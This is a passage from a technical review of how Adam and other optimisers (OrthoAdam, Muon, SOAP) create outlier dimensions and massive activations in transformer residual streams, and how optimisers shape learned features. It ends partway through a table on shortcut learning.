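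| RMSNorm with separate gains | modified | 230 | 381 |
| Single-gain | ordinary | not reported | 323 |

OrthoAdam hardly helps when the normalisation layers have a separate gain for each coordinate. It lowered kurtosis somewhat with LayerNorm and raised it with RMSNorm, but each setting has only one result, so either change could be due to the random seed. Separate gains give the architecture its own preferred axes, so Adam's use of the stored axes is not the only possible cause of outlier dimensions. Most released language models have separate gains, so changing only their optimiser's axes might not have prevented their outliers.

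Elhage and colleagues found the converse, that outliers still appeared when they removed the gains and kept Adam. Either the gains or Adam is apparently enough to produce outliers, so an experiment that removes only one and still finds outliers can't show that the one it removed doesn't cause them.

The longer runs, which used the same architecture, qualify the result for ordinary softmax because they include separate figures for the first token. With OrthoAdam and ordinary softmax, the 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model had a kurtosis of 446 at the first token but only 20 at the others, compared with 515 and 142 under Adam. The 60-million-parameter model showed the same pattern. In GPT-2, OrthoAdam therefore removes most of the outliers at other tokens even without the modified softmax, and the remaining outliers are concentrated at the first token. Under Adam, the modified softmax mainly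 affected the first token, lowering its kurtosis from 515 to 175 while leaving that of the other tokens at about 140.

In the model with the Llama 2 architecture, however, OrthoAdam alone left kurtosis almost unchanged, at 436 for the first token and 170 for the others, compared with 435 and 170 under Adam. The model's largest values were also within about 1% of those under Adam. Two runs with different optimisers would rarely match so closely, so this result needs replication before it can be treated as strong evidence. With both changes, kurtosis fell to 4.2 for the first token and 6.9 for the others.

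Ordinary softmax can't fully explain the remaining outliers in GPT-2. It acts on attention scores, which stay the same when the whole stream rotates. Like single-gain normalisation, it can therefore affect how large a vector grows but cannot align it with a stored axis. If OrthoAdam had fully removed the optimiser's preference for the stored axes, a large first-token vector would point in a random direction and have a kurtosis of about 3.

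Something in these models must therefore still have distinguished the stored coordinates. OrthoAdam's rotations may not mix the stream coordinates in every matrix. The appendix specifies a rotation that does so for the layers that write to the stream. But a matrix that reads from the stream has neurons on one side and stream coordinates on the other, and mixing only the neurons would leave Adam's bias toward the stored coordinates intact. The kurtosis of 323 could then be another effect of Adam that appears once the softmax creates a large vector for it to act on. Repeating the run with ordinary softmax and rotating the stream side of every matrix, including the embeddings, would test this explanation.

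### Rotations and training speed

Maes and colleagues rotated gradients in the same way at about the same time, to find out why Adam trains transformers so much faster than SGD. They measured training speed rather than activation size, and varied which weights the rotation mixes. In the table, a unit is an entry of the vector that enters or leaves a weight matrix, such as a neuron or a stream coordinate.

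| Rotation | Weights that it mixes | Effect on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Global | all weights of the network | 16% slower |
| Layer-wise | all weights of one matrix | slower, but less than global |
| Input-wise | the weights leaving one unit | slower, but less than layer-wise |
| Output-wise | the weights entering one unit | no slower |
| Along singular directions | both sides of one matrix, following its gradient | faster |

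The matrix for a full rotation of 124 million weights would not fit in any computer's memory, so the researchers shuffled the weights randomly, divided them into blocks of 768 and rotated each block. As a check, they trained the model with SGD under a global rotation, and its loss curve did not change. The slowdown under rotation therefore comes from Adam and not from numerical errors in the rotation.

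The global rotation slows Adam because it makes the second moments more alike. Each rotated coordinate combines weights from many neurons and layers, so Adam can no longer give larger steps to a group of weights with small gradients. In separate tests on each type of matrix, rotating the embedding matrix as a whole did the most damage. When Maes and colleagues mixed only the entries within each token's own vector, they found no noticeable damage. They suggest that the difference is due to word frequency. Rare tokens seldom receive a gradient, and Adam can compensate with larger steps only if it keeps their second moments separate from those of common tokens.

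A token's embedding vector is its initial contribution to the residual stream, so the harmless rotation is the one that mixes stream coordinates. Adam's advantage on the embeddings therefore comes from treating tokens differently from one another, rather than stream coordinates. The value matrices in attention, which read from the stream, are a partial exception. Rotating the weights that enter each of their units slowed training about as much as rotating the whole matrix. But the effect was modest, and rotating all of the network's matrices in this way didn't slow training overall.

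The rotation that made training faster uses the singular directions of each matrix's gradient, which Maes and colleagues recomputed every few hundred steps. If someone stored the same network in rotated coordinates, these directions would rotate with it, and Adam would take the same steps, rotated in the same way. Unlike OrthoAdam, this version of Adam therefore has no preference for the stored axes. It still trained faster than ordinary Adam, so the stored axes are not the best available for Adam, though they may be better than random ones. Measuring kurtosis in this model would be a good test of the theory, which predicts a value near 3 if normalisation also treats all axes alike.

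### Whether the two studies conflict

Maes and colleagues report that random rotations harm Adam, while Kaul and colleagues report that OrthoAdam has no performance penalty. The results differ mostly because the rotations mix different sets of weights. The 16% slowdown comes from a rotation that mixes all the weights of the network. For a layer that writes to the stream, OrthoAdam mixes only weights that leave the same neuron. This corresponds to the input-wise rotation, which causes a smaller slowdown.

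OrthoAdam also slightly worsened perplexity in the results of Kaul and colleagues. They based their claim on comparing models that have both OrthoAdam and the modified softmax with models that have neither. This comparison hides the penalty because the modified softmax slightly improved perplexity in most cases. In the nine pairs of models that differ only in the optimiser, perplexity was 0.1 to 0.5 higher with OrthoAdam in eight and tied in the ninth. A modest slowdown in training would produce a difference of about this size near the end, when the loss is falling slowly.

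The results are compatible because Adam gains little speed from adapting to individual coordinates of the residual stream, while the outlier dimensions seem to depend on that adaptation. If so, engineers could prevent the outliers without losing much of Adam's speed.

Kaul and colleagues found only a small penalty from using OrthoAdam, but they trained only language models, and the penalty may be different for image models. When Maes and colleagues applied the global rotation to a vision transformer with 22 million parameters, training slowed by 96%. Rotation made almost no difference in ResNet-50, a convolutional network for images.

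### Muon and the weights it leaves to Adam

Muon offers another way to test Adam's role, since it trains language models efficiently and ignores the choice of axes. In practice it doesn't compute the singular values of the momentum matrix. It rescales the matrix and then applies the following formula to the result, X, five times:

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

*MuonQ* (2026), a paper on storing Muon's momentum in fewer bits, lists the standard constants as a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. Each application changes the singular values of X but not its singular directions. Singular values of 1 and 0.1, for example, end up at about 0.70 and 0.71. The singular values don't become exactly equal, but the approximate version is still as equivariant as the exact one, because every term is a function of XXᵀ multiplied by X, the form Singh's theorem requires.

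Models trained with Muon are still partly trained with Adam. Muon works on matrices inside the network, and the standard protocol in *MuonQ* trains the embeddings and the final unembedding matrix with AdamW. In GPT-2 Small, these two matrices share one set of about 39 million weights, nearly a third of the model. Normalisation gains are not matrices, so they also need another optimiser.

The symmetry argument requires every update that touches the residual stream to be equivariant, and AdamW's updates to the embeddings are not. They can make some stored coordinates special, and later layers may then build on those directions, even though Muon alone would not have favoured them. Outliers should still be weaker than in a model trained entirely with Adam, because fewer matrices favour the same axes, but the kurtosis need not be 3. Low kurtosis in a Muon-trained model would therefore support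 the view that Adam privileges coordinates, while high kurtosis would be ambiguous, because the embeddings or the gains could be responsible.

Storing the momentum in 4 or 8 bits, as MuonQ does to save memory, could also weaken the rotational symmetry. Simple rounding acts on each entry separately, so rotating a matrix before rounding it gives a different result from rotating it afterwards.

A cleaner test would use Muon for the inner matrices, single-gain normalisation, and a version of Adam that keeps one second moment per token for the embeddings and the unembedding. The results of Maes and colleagues suggest that this last change would do little harm to training, since Adam's advantage in the embeddings comes from adapting to each token separately. No part of the optimiser would then favour a stored coordinate of the stream, and any outlier dimensions that still appeared would need a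 different explanation.

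## How Adam could produce outlier dimensions, and the rival causes

The experiments with other optimisers show that Adam's separate scaling of each weight contributes to outlier dimensions, but not how. Nobody has derived the outliers from Adam's update rule, and He and colleagues consider such predictions beyond the current tools of deep learning theory. A full explanation has to account for why one direction of the residual stream becomes very large and why that direction lies on a stored coordinate. Most of the proposed rival causes explain only the size.

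### A steady gradient among noisy ones

Adam divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's typical size, so a weight with a small gradient can still move far if the gradient is consistent. A constructed example with two weights illustrates how this could favour the stored axes, though it is not a published model of training.

Suppose the gradient has a steady component of 0.1 along one direction and only noise, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, along the perpendicular direction. If Adam averages over enough steps, the noise cancels out of the average gradient. It does not cancel out of the second moment, which averages squared gradients, because squares are never negative.

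If the steady direction is a stored axis, the first weight's average gradient and root-mean-square gradient are both 0.1. Their ratio is 1, so the weight moves a full step. The second weight's average gradient is zero, so it does not move.

If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, both weights receive a mixture of signal and noise. Each has an average gradient of 0.1/√2 = 0.071 and a root-mean-square gradient of √((0.01 + 1)/2) = 0.711, so each moves about 0.1 of a step. Together they move about 0.14 of a step along the steady direction. Growth is therefore seven times as fast when the steady direction lies on an axis, whereas gradient descent would move equally fast either way. If there is noise in many perpendicular directions and the steady direction is spread evenly over many coordinates, Adam's speed falls to 0.1 of a step.

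The advantage depends on the noise. If the steady direction is as noisy as the others, Adam moves about 0.1 of a step along it in either orientation. If the perpendicular noise has a standard deviation below 0.1, Adam moves farther along the steady direction when it lies at 45 degrees to the axes, reaching 1.41 steps when there is no noise. Adam's first step resembles this noise-free case, which is why it favours vectors with entries of equal size.

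This example differs from a transformer in two ways. First, a transformer starts with random weights, so no direction of the stream should be systematically less noisy than the others before training creates that difference. Second, the example assumes a direction that already lies on an axis, but many directions in the stream could serve the same purpose, because later layers can learn to read any of them. The directions nearest the axes might grow first, and later layers might then build on them, but this is a conjecture.

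### What keeps large coordinates large

The closest measurement of such a mechanism comes from McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*. "Massive activations" are extreme values, often hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, that appear at a few coordinates and a few tokens, usually including the first. McClendon and colleagues collected the weights w that write to one coordinate, together with their gradient g, and calculated what they call the maintaining force:

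G = −⟨w, g⟩ / ‖w‖²

Here ⟨w, g⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries of w and g. G is positive when the loss pushes the weights to grow along their current direction. Weight decay shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient, so they grow only if G is larger than λ.

In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, λ was 0.01, but the force on the large coordinates was only about 0.0001 when calculated from raw gradients. When McClendon and colleagues divided the gradients by the square root of Adam's second moment, the force on the large coordinates exceeded λ, while the force on random coordinates stayed near zero. Their explanation, as in the example, is that a small but persistent gradient has a small second moment, so Adam amplifies it.

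This is good evidence that Adam's division sustains the large coordinates, but weaker evidence that dividing separately for each weight matters, because scalar-Adam also divides by a small number when gradients are small throughout the network. Recalculating the force with one shared second moment would show how much the separate scaling adds.

Weight decay limits how large the coordinates become. When McClendon and colleagues trained a 51-million-parameter model with different weight decay strengths λ, the largest activation peaked at a size roughly proportional to 1/√λ, so quadrupling the decay roughly halved the peak. Without decay, the activation did not reach a peak during the run. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that the largest activations exceeded 12,000 when training used no weight decay, and perplexity did not improve.

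The square root suggests that the gradient was not perfectly steady. Growth and decay balance at the peak, so if Adam always pushed with the same strength, four times the decay would reduce the peak to a quarter rather than half. The push must therefore have been weaker in the runs where the activation grew larger, perhaps because the gradient became less consistent.

Chance seems to determine which coordinates become large. Three Pythia models of the same size, trained from different seeds, had no coordinate in common among their top three. In one of them, the eventual top three were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000, but they separated from the rest much more slowly. McClendon and colleagues ranked the coordinates by size and found that the largest ratio between neighbours rose from near 1 early in training to about 17 at the end, by which time many middle-ranked coordinates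 had shrunk. The force after Adam's scaling was similar for the coordinates that survived and those that later collapsed, so it doesn't explain why only a few survive.

Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026), in *S2D*, also propose that long training with AdamW causes the outliers. They compared three image encoders, CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2, each trained more extensively than the one before. In the ninth layer, the three strongest singular directions of the weight matrix accounted for 19% of the largest activation's magnitude in CLIP and 99% in SigLIP2. But the models differ in more than training length, and no comparison model used another optimiser from the start. The measured activations also appear to lie inside the MLP layers, where the nonlinearity already makes the axes special. When they fine-tuned an AdamW-trained model with Muon, the large outliers remained, which fits the prediction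 that outliers persist after a switch to an optimiser that would not have created them.

### Learning rates, epsilon and SOAP

He and colleagues tested which of Adam's settings affect outliers. Lowering the maximum learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 reduced kurtosis without slowing training. So did raising ε, the constant that Adam adds to the denominator, from 10⁻⁶ towards 3 × 10⁻⁴ in models of 130 million parameters.

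A large ε limits how much Adam can amplify small gradients. In the two-weight example, setting ε to 1 reduces the advantage of lying on an axis from a factor of 7 to about 1.6. In a model with 7 billion parameters, raising ε to 10⁻⁵ kept peak kurtosis below 10, compared with more than 600 at the usual setting, but slowed training considerably.

A more specific test used SOAP, an optimiser that runs Adam in a rotated basis. For each weight matrix, SOAP keeps running averages of GGᵀ and GᵀG, where G is the gradient. It rotates the gradient into the basis formed by the eigenvectors of these averages, applies Adam there, and rotates the step back. If we rotated the coordinates in which the network is stored, the eigenvectors would rotate with them, so SOAP does not privilege the stored axes. Like Adam, it still adapts the step size separately for each coordinate in the basis it uses.

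The table shows results for a 125-million-parameter language model. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above, except that the SOAP row uses the original ε. The unnormalised model uses the block that He and colleagues designed to work without normalising the stream.

| Training setting | Kurtosis with LayerNorm | Kurtosis in the unnormalised model |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, original settings | 25.6 | 3.6 |
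| Without dropout | 46.7 | 7.1 |
| Higher learning rate | 61.4 | 12.0 |
| Larger ε | 43.6 | 6.0 |
| SOAP instead of AdamW | 5.1 | 1.2 |

SOAP also gave the best perplexity in both columns, so weaker training doesn't explain its low kurtosis. With LayerNorm, rounding weights and activations to 8 bits raised perplexity from 14.8 to 16.4 for the model trained with SOAP, and from 15.4 to 59 for the model trained with AdamW at the higher learning rate.

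The dropout result removes one suspect, since kurtosis nearly doubled in both models when He and colleagues turned dropout off.

The LayerNorm result is harder to reconcile with the experiments of Kaul and colleagues. The LayerNorm model had ordinary softmax and a separate gain for each coordinate, and in their experiments either was enough to bring outliers back under OrthoAdam. Yet SOAP reduced the model's kurtosis to 5.1. One possible reason is that SOAP rotates both sides of a weight matrix, while OrthoAdam may leave the stream side of some matrices unrotated. The two groups also measured kurtosis differently. On He and colleagues' measure, random directions have a kurtosis between 1 and 3, so SOAP did not completely remove the preference for coordinates.

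Adam can produce mild outliers without attention or text. He and colleagues trained a six-layer MLP to classify small images, a task on which SGD learns as fast as Adam. Adam again produced higher kurtosis, with peaks around 40 in single layers, while SGD's kurtosis fell during training when the network had normalisation layers. These peaks were much lower than in language models. Kurtosis also stayed low in vision transformers, where the average across layers peaked at about 20. Something about language modelling therefore makes the outliers extreme.

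He and colleagues also propose a mechanism that does not require a steady gradient. If a step changes a coordinate from x to x + δ, its fourth power changes by

4x³δ + 6x²δ² + smaller terms

When δ keeps changing sign, the first-order term tends to cancel over many steps, but the second-order term is always positive and is largest where x is already large. Big, erratic steps could therefore raise kurtosis even without consistently pushing in one direction. In models trained without momentum, the second-order term drove the increase, and lower learning rates, a larger ε and SOAP all reduced it. With the usual momentum, however, the first-order term dominated. The measurements do not show whether outliers in ordinary training grow mainly through steady drift or through accumulated erratic steps.

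### Similar tokens and the kurtosis identity

An identity derived by He and colleagues separates the size of the outliers from their position. Let X be a matrix with n rows, one per token, and d columns, one per stream coordinate, scaled so that its mean squared entry is 1. XᵀX contains the dot products between columns, and XXᵀ contains the dot products between rows. Both matrices have the same sum of squared entries, because

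Tr(XᵀX XᵀX) = Tr(XXᵀ XXᵀ)

The diagonal entries of XᵀX are the total squared values of the coordinates, and the sum of their squares is n²d times the kurtosis. This gives

n²d × kurtosis + (squared dot products between different coordinates) = (squared dot products between all pairs of tokens)

If the tokens' vectors are very similar, the right-hand side is large, so either the kurtosis or the correlations between coordinates on the left-hand side must be large too.

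For example, suppose two tokens have the same vector, (1.41, 0). Only the first coordinate is nonzero, so kurtosis is 2, the maximum for two coordinates. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees turns each into (1, 1). The tokens are still equally similar, but kurtosis falls to 1, its minimum, and the two coordinates become perfectly correlated. Similarity between tokens thus sets an upper limit on kurtosis, and the choice of axes determines how close kurtosis comes to that limit.

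Kurtosis in Adam-trained models can come close to the limit. In one layer of a model with 1.2 billion parameters and a width of 2,048, kurtosis peaked above 1,000 while the average similarity between tokens peaked above 0.8. If every pair of tokens had a similarity of exactly 0.8, the limit would be about 0.64 × 2,048 = 1,311. Most of what the tokens had in common was therefore probably in very few coordinates.

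Tokens were more similar under SOAP than under Adam, but kurtosis was lower. The similarity appeared as correlations between coordinates rather than as high kurtosis. Token similarity alone therefore doesn't explain why Adam raised kurtosis, which makes this some of the clearest evidence on what the stored axes contribute.

The identity also clarifies the role of normalisation. He et al. found outliers under every kind of normalisation they tried, whether applied before or after each layer. Their block without normalisation had far fewer, but it also scaled down each layer's output and normalised the queries and keys in attention, which stops heads from concentrating on a single token. The next table separates the effects of these changes in 130-million-parameter models, with averages and standard deviations over three seeds.

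| Architecture | Peak kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Standard block with RMSNorm | 132 ± 21 |
| Also scaled-down layer outputs | 46 ± 14 |
| Also normalised queries and keys | 13 ± 10 |
| Both changes, with no normalisation of the stream | 4.3 ± 1.5 |
| Scaled-down outputs, with the stream normalised only for queries and keys | 64 ± 50 |

The two accompanying changes produced most of the reduction, even with every standard normalisation layer in place. Removing most of the normalisation without controlling attention left kurtosis high in some runs. The versions with lower kurtosis also had lower peak similarity between tokens. He and colleagues attribute extreme outliers to an interaction between normalisation and Adam. The results fit this explanation if architecture mainly affects how similar the tokens become, while Adam determines how much of that similarity falls on single coordinates.

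### Embeddings that share a direction

Adam can also make token embeddings more alike. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) argues that Adam's second moment causes the embedding vectors of language models to cluster away from the origin instead of spreading around it.

The argument starts at the output. If h is the final stream vector and eᵢ the embedding of token i, the model scores that token as eᵢ · h and turns the scores into probabilities pᵢ. The gradient for each embedding is

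gᵢ = (pᵢ − 1)h for the correct token, and gᵢ = pᵢh for every other token

The probabilities add up to 1, so these gradients add up to zero. Gradient descent multiplies all of them by the same learning rate, so the average embedding stays where it started, with or without momentum.

Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, which is the square root of its second moment. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that a token's second moment is roughly proportional to how often the token occurs. If one token is 100 times as common as another, Adam therefore divides its gradients by a number about 10 times as large. Equal and opposite gradients on the two tokens then produce updates that don't cancel, so the average embedding moves.

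Coupled Adam replaces the separate second moments with their average over the vocabulary. In a 125-million-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, this reduced the length of the average embedding from 82% to 3% of the typical embedding length. The loss fell from 3.03 to 2.97, and the correlation between the model's word similarities and human ratings rose from 0.05 to 0.57. The loss improved less in larger models, and with only 5 billion training tokens the 760-million-parameter model did slightly worse than with standard Adam.

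This experiment shows that Adam creates a shared direction, but not that it creates outlier dimensions. Coupled Adam averages the second moment over tokens but keeps a separate one for each stream coordinate, so it can favour the stored axes as much as ordinary Adam does. A shared direction could contribute to the outliers, though. When a model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, as GPT-2 does, a common component in the embeddings makes all tokens more similar as they enter the stream. The kurtosis identity implies that this similarity raises the limit on kurtosis. Measuring the stream's kurtosis under Coupled Adam would show whether this effect matters in practice.

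The result also seems to conflict with Maes and colleagues' finding that Adam trains embeddings faster because it treats tokens differently. Coupled Adam removes that difference in treatment, yet it usually reaches a slightly lower loss. Training length might explain the conflict, since the benefit of Coupled Adam tends to grow with the amount of data.

### Causes of size and causes of position

We can test the remaining proposals by asking whether each cause would work just as well if the whole residual stream were rotated. If it would, it cannot by itself explain why large values lie at single stored coordinates. Adam, or something else that depends on the axes, must put them there.

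| Proposed cause | Could make a direction large | Could favour a stored coordinate without Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Attention sinks | yes | no |
| Separate normalisation gains | yes | yes |
| Skewed token frequencies | yes | no |
| Inheritance from MLP neurons | not addressed | no |

### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that attention heads attend to when they have nothing useful to retrieve. Massive activations tend to appear at the same token.

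*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) offers a reason for that token's large vector. As McClendon and colleagues summarise it, a token that many later tokens attend to receives gradients from all of them. Normalisation divides the gradient passing back to a token by the root mean square of its vector, so a longer vector reduces the accumulated gradient. When training weakened the gradient through attention's value path, the massive activations shrank but the sinks remained.

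McClendon and colleagues tested the relationship by zeroing large coordinates one at a time. The gradient changed roughly in inverse proportion to the root mean square of the whole vector, which changed by only about 5% when the largest coordinate was zeroed. The effect thus depends on the vector's length, which doesn't change when the basis is rotated. It could explain why a large vector is useful to the network, but not why its size would be concentrated in one coordinate.

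In the trained network, large activations appear before the attention sink or in the same layer. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) found massive activations two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes a similar chain in which unusually large weights produce large activations, which then attract attention. This is the order within one pass through the trained network, and the sink may still be what makes large activations useful during training.

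In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) separated the two phenomena by changing the optimiser. They trained transformers with one to three layers on sequences of characters. After most characters, the next one followed fixed probabilities, which an MLP layer could learn alone. After any of three trigger characters, the model had to copy the preceding character, which required attention. The attention head copied the preceding character at the triggers and otherwise attended to the first token.

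The first token's vector also became much longer than the others with Adam but not with SGD, although the sink formed with both. Replacing softmax with ReLU, which lets a head's attention weights all be zero, removed both the sink and the long vector. In this small task, the long vector therefore needed both a sink and Adam.

A vector's length does not depend on the choice of axes, so Guo and colleagues show that Adam can affect size as well as position. Adam's separate scaling along stored axes may not cause the effect on size, because the OrthoAdam models of Kaul and colleagues seem to have kept long vectors while spreading them over many coordinates. Repeating Guo and colleagues' task with scalar-Adam would test whether Adam's overall adaptation is enough to produce the length.

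Sinks and massive activations can also vary separately in larger models. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, turning off weight decay produced enormous activations without strengthening the sinks. When Kaul and colleagues nearly eliminated sinks with a modified softmax, Adam still produced strong outliers at ordinary tokens. Sinks probably explain much of the extreme size of activations at the first token, but they cannot be the only cause of outlier dimensions.

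A related idea is that the network creates massive activations as a makeshift memory because every layer can overwrite the stream. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested this by adding a second stream to which layers could only append. The massive activations persisted, which counts against the idea.

### Normalisation gains

Of the proposals in the table, only separate gains could favour stored coordinates without Adam, because each gain belongs to one coordinate. Kaul and colleagues found that these gains can restore outliers under OrthoAdam. Other evidence suggests that gains play a smaller part. In the experiments of He and colleagues, outliers appeared under Adam without gains, and SOAP removed most of the outliers in a model with gains.

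In the network studied by McClendon and colleagues, the gain at the largest coordinate was similar to the gains at other large coordinates, which suggests that one unusual gain did not single out that coordinate. Training a network with a separate gain for each coordinate and a fully equivariant optimiser for every weight matrix, including the embeddings, would show how far the gains alone can produce outlier dimensions.

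### Token frequency

A few words make up a large share of any text. Puccetti and colleagues (2022), in *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency*, found that the values of outlier coordinates in BERT and RoBERTa correlate with how often the encoded token occurs in the training data. They concluded that this skew in word frequency, rather than the transformer architecture, causes the outliers.

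*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) proposes a function for such coordinates. In many recent models, the outlier dimensions of the last layer raise the scores of frequent tokens. A common word is a reasonable guess when the context gives little information. When the context makes another word more likely, the remaining coordinates together outweigh the outliers.

Skewed token frequencies are a plausible reason for a large direction that hardly changes with context, and they could help explain why outliers are more extreme in language models than in image classifiers. But the unembedding matrix could read a preference for common tokens from any direction, so frequency cannot explain why the direction lies on an axis. The evidence from BERT is also correlational. Training on artificial text with equally frequent tokens would test whether the skew causes the outliers.

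Token frequency could work through Adam in two ways. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk showed that unequal frequencies give tokens unequal second moments, which shifts the embeddings in a common direction. Preferring common words is also useful in nearly every context, so the gradient towards that preference may be unusually steady early in training, before the model has learned it. Adam amplifies steady gradients, but nobody seems to have measured whether this one is steadier than others.

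### Inheritance from MLP neurons

De Varda and colleagues propose that residual stream coordinates inherit their responses from a few MLP neurons. This proposal concerns what the coordinates mean rather than how large they are. It builds on Yamins and Nayebi (2026), who argue that networks trained on the same difficult task converge on similar individual units when a nonlinearity acts on each unit separately. Their argument covers MLP neurons but not the residual stream.

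The neurons' special axes don't automatically give the residual stream special axes. Each neuron writes to the stream along a direction set by its outgoing weights, and rotating the stream rotates all of these directions without changing the neurons. Something must therefore make the outgoing weights sparse in the stored basis, and de Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam does. Their proposal describes a way Adam might produce outlier dimensions, so it isn't a rival explanation.

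Adam could still produce such sparsity, even though equal-sized steps would work against it, if only a few of the weights entering a coordinate have consistent gradients. As the steady-gradient example suggests, Adam would move those weights by nearly full steps and the noisy ones hardly at all. The coordinate would then take most of its input from a few neurons, even if all the gradients were about equally large. One could test this by comparing how consistent these gradients are early in training with how large the weights are at the end, or by checking whether the weights are less sparse in a model trained with SOAP.

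## How the optimiser changes the features a network learns

Outlier dimensions concern how a network stores its activations, but the optimiser may also affect which features the network learns. A feature is a property of the input that the network's internal values track. A large network can usually fit its training data in many ways. If every cow in a set of training images stands on grass, a classifier can recognise cows by their shape or by the background, and both solutions reach the same training loss. The optimiser then partly determines which solution the network finds.

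Networks trained with gradient descent tend to use the simplest feature that works, which researchers call simplicity bias. The term covers two related findings: the finished network may rely only on simple features, or training may pass through increasingly complex solutions, with simple features learned first. An optimiser can change the order of learning without changing the final solution, so a fair comparison of optimisers has to rule out that one network is merely at an earlier stage of learning than the other.

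### A straight boundary and a bent one

In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) constructed a two-class problem on which gradient descent and a simplified Adam provably learn different features. Each input is a point in the plane. The positive class forms two round clusters on the right, one above the horizontal axis and one below, and the negative class forms one cluster on the left. In one version, the positive clusters are centred at (2.66, 1.15) and (2.66, −1.15), the negative cluster is centred at (−2.90, 0), and all three have a standard deviation of 1.

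The first coordinate alone separates the classes almost perfectly. The second adds a little information, because a point far above or below the axis is more likely to be positive. The best boundary therefore bends to the left at the top and bottom.

The network has one layer of ReLU neurons:

f(x) = Σₖ aₖ ReLU(wₖ · x)

Half of the output weights aₖ are +1 and half are −1, on average, and they stay fixed. Training changes only the incoming weights wₖ. The loss is the average of −y f(x), where y is the label, +1 or −1. A neuron passes gradients back only for the points that activate it, so gradient descent moves its weights in the direction

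aₖ × average of (y x if wₖ · x ≥ 0, otherwise 0)

For the clusters described above, this direction is (1.33, 0.0022) when the neuron has a positive output weight and its incoming weights point 10 degrees above the horizontal. The first entry is large because both positive clusters lie to the right. The second is tiny because the contributions of the upper and lower clusters almost cancel, but not exactly, since the upper cluster activates the neuron slightly more often.

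Gradient descent moves the neuron almost horizontally, which turns it towards the axis. Vasudeva and colleagues proved that every neuron ends up pointing directly right or left. The network then uses only the first coordinate, and its boundary is a straight vertical line.

The analysis of Adam uses a version without running averages, which moves each weight by the sign of its gradient. The direction (1.33, 0.0022) becomes (1, 1), so the tiny second entry counts as much as the first. Neurons with positive output weights end up on the upper diagonal if they start above the axis and on the lower diagonal if they start below it. For neurons with negative output weights, the second entry alternates in sign from step to step and cancels out, so these neurons end up pointing left. Adding up the outputs of all the neurons gives a boundary at x₁ = −|x₂|/3, so the network has learned to use both coordinates,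 and its boundary bends in the same direction as the best one.

These theorems assume unlimited data and endless training, so they establish a difference in the solution reached, not in training speed. Vasudeva and colleagues found the same difference with 5,000 training points, a standard classification loss and Adam with long running averages. At comparable training loss, Adam's test accuracy was 0.32 percentage points higher.

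### Turning the data

The clusters in this problem line up with the axes of the plane. To test how much that matters, DePavia and colleagues rotated all the points by π/32 (about 5.6 degrees) and trained the same kind of network. Gradient descent's boundary rotated by the same angle, as its equivariance requires. Adam's boundary became a straight line at 45 degrees to the axes, farther from the best boundary than gradient descent's.

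Such a small turn matters because it changes the signs of the gradient entries. Before the turn, a neuron 10 degrees above the axis has the direction (1.33, 0.0022), and its mirror image below the axis has (1.33, −0.0022). The second entries have opposite signs, so sign updates move the two neurons towards different diagonals. After the turn, the directions are (1.32, 0.132) and (1.32, 0.128). All four entries are positive, and taking signs discards the slight difference between the neurons, so both take the step (1, 1). The neurons with negative output weights move the opposite way, and all the neurons end up on one line.

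DePavia and colleagues proved that for every angle up to 45 degrees, there is an arrangement of the clusters for which sign updates learn this straight boundary. The example at 5.6 degrees lies outside the theorem's conditions, but both Adam and sign updates behaved as the theorem predicts, even when the network had bias terms and trainable output weights.

Turning the clusters reduces accuracy by far more than the bend had increased it. The line from gradient descent misclassifies about 0.3% of points in either orientation. The boundary that the theory predicts for sign updates also misclassifies about 0.3% before the turn, but about 3% after it. A boundary with a richer shape is therefore not always more accurate. Vasudeva and colleagues proved that the bent boundary makes fewer errors than the straight one only under certain conditions, including that the positive clusters are far enough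 apart relative to their spread.

DePavia and colleagues then chose Adam's axes using the gradients. Before training, they computed the gradient g at random settings of the weights, averaged the matrices ggᵀ, and used the eigenvectors of the average as the axes. These axes turn with the gradients, as SOAP's do, and they proved that the boundary then turns with the data for any deterministic optimiser that uses only gradients. In their experiments, Adam's boundary was once again bent at every angle they plotted.

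The proof guarantees that the boundary is the same at every angle, but not that it bends. To get the bend, DePavia and colleagues also had to raise ε, the constant in Adam's denominator, from 10⁻⁸ to 3. Raising ε without changing the axes gave a nearly straight boundary even on the original data, so the bend required both changes.

On this problem, Adam learned the richer feature only because the useful directions in the data matched the axes along which it scaled the gradients. A language model's input also has natural axes, one for each token. Because of these axes, Adam could learn different features than gradient descent does, whether or not the residual stream has a privileged basis.

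### Shortcuts in the training data

Vasudeva and colleagues also tested Adam and SGD on data with spurious features, which predict the label during training but not afterwards. In one experiment, handwritten zeros had a small red patch in the corner, and ones and twos had a green patch. The colours were swapped at test time, so a network that relied on the patch would give the wrong answer.

Another test used images with a digit above a photograph of a car or truck. The label always matched the vehicle, and the digit agreed with the label in 95% of the training images. The more the network relied on the digit, the lower its accuracy on the worst group of images, such as trucks below the digit that usually accompanied cars.

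The last test in the table used strings of bits. The correct label was a complicated function of eight bits, and one other bit, the shortcut, usually matched the label. To find out what the network had learned, Vasudeva and colleagues retrained only its last layer to predict either the complicated function or the shortcut, then measured the correlation between the predictions and the true values.

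| Test | Measure | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with coloured patches | accuracy with the colours swapped | 66.6% | 86% |
| Digits above vehicles | accuracy on the worst group | 0.8% | 14.2% |
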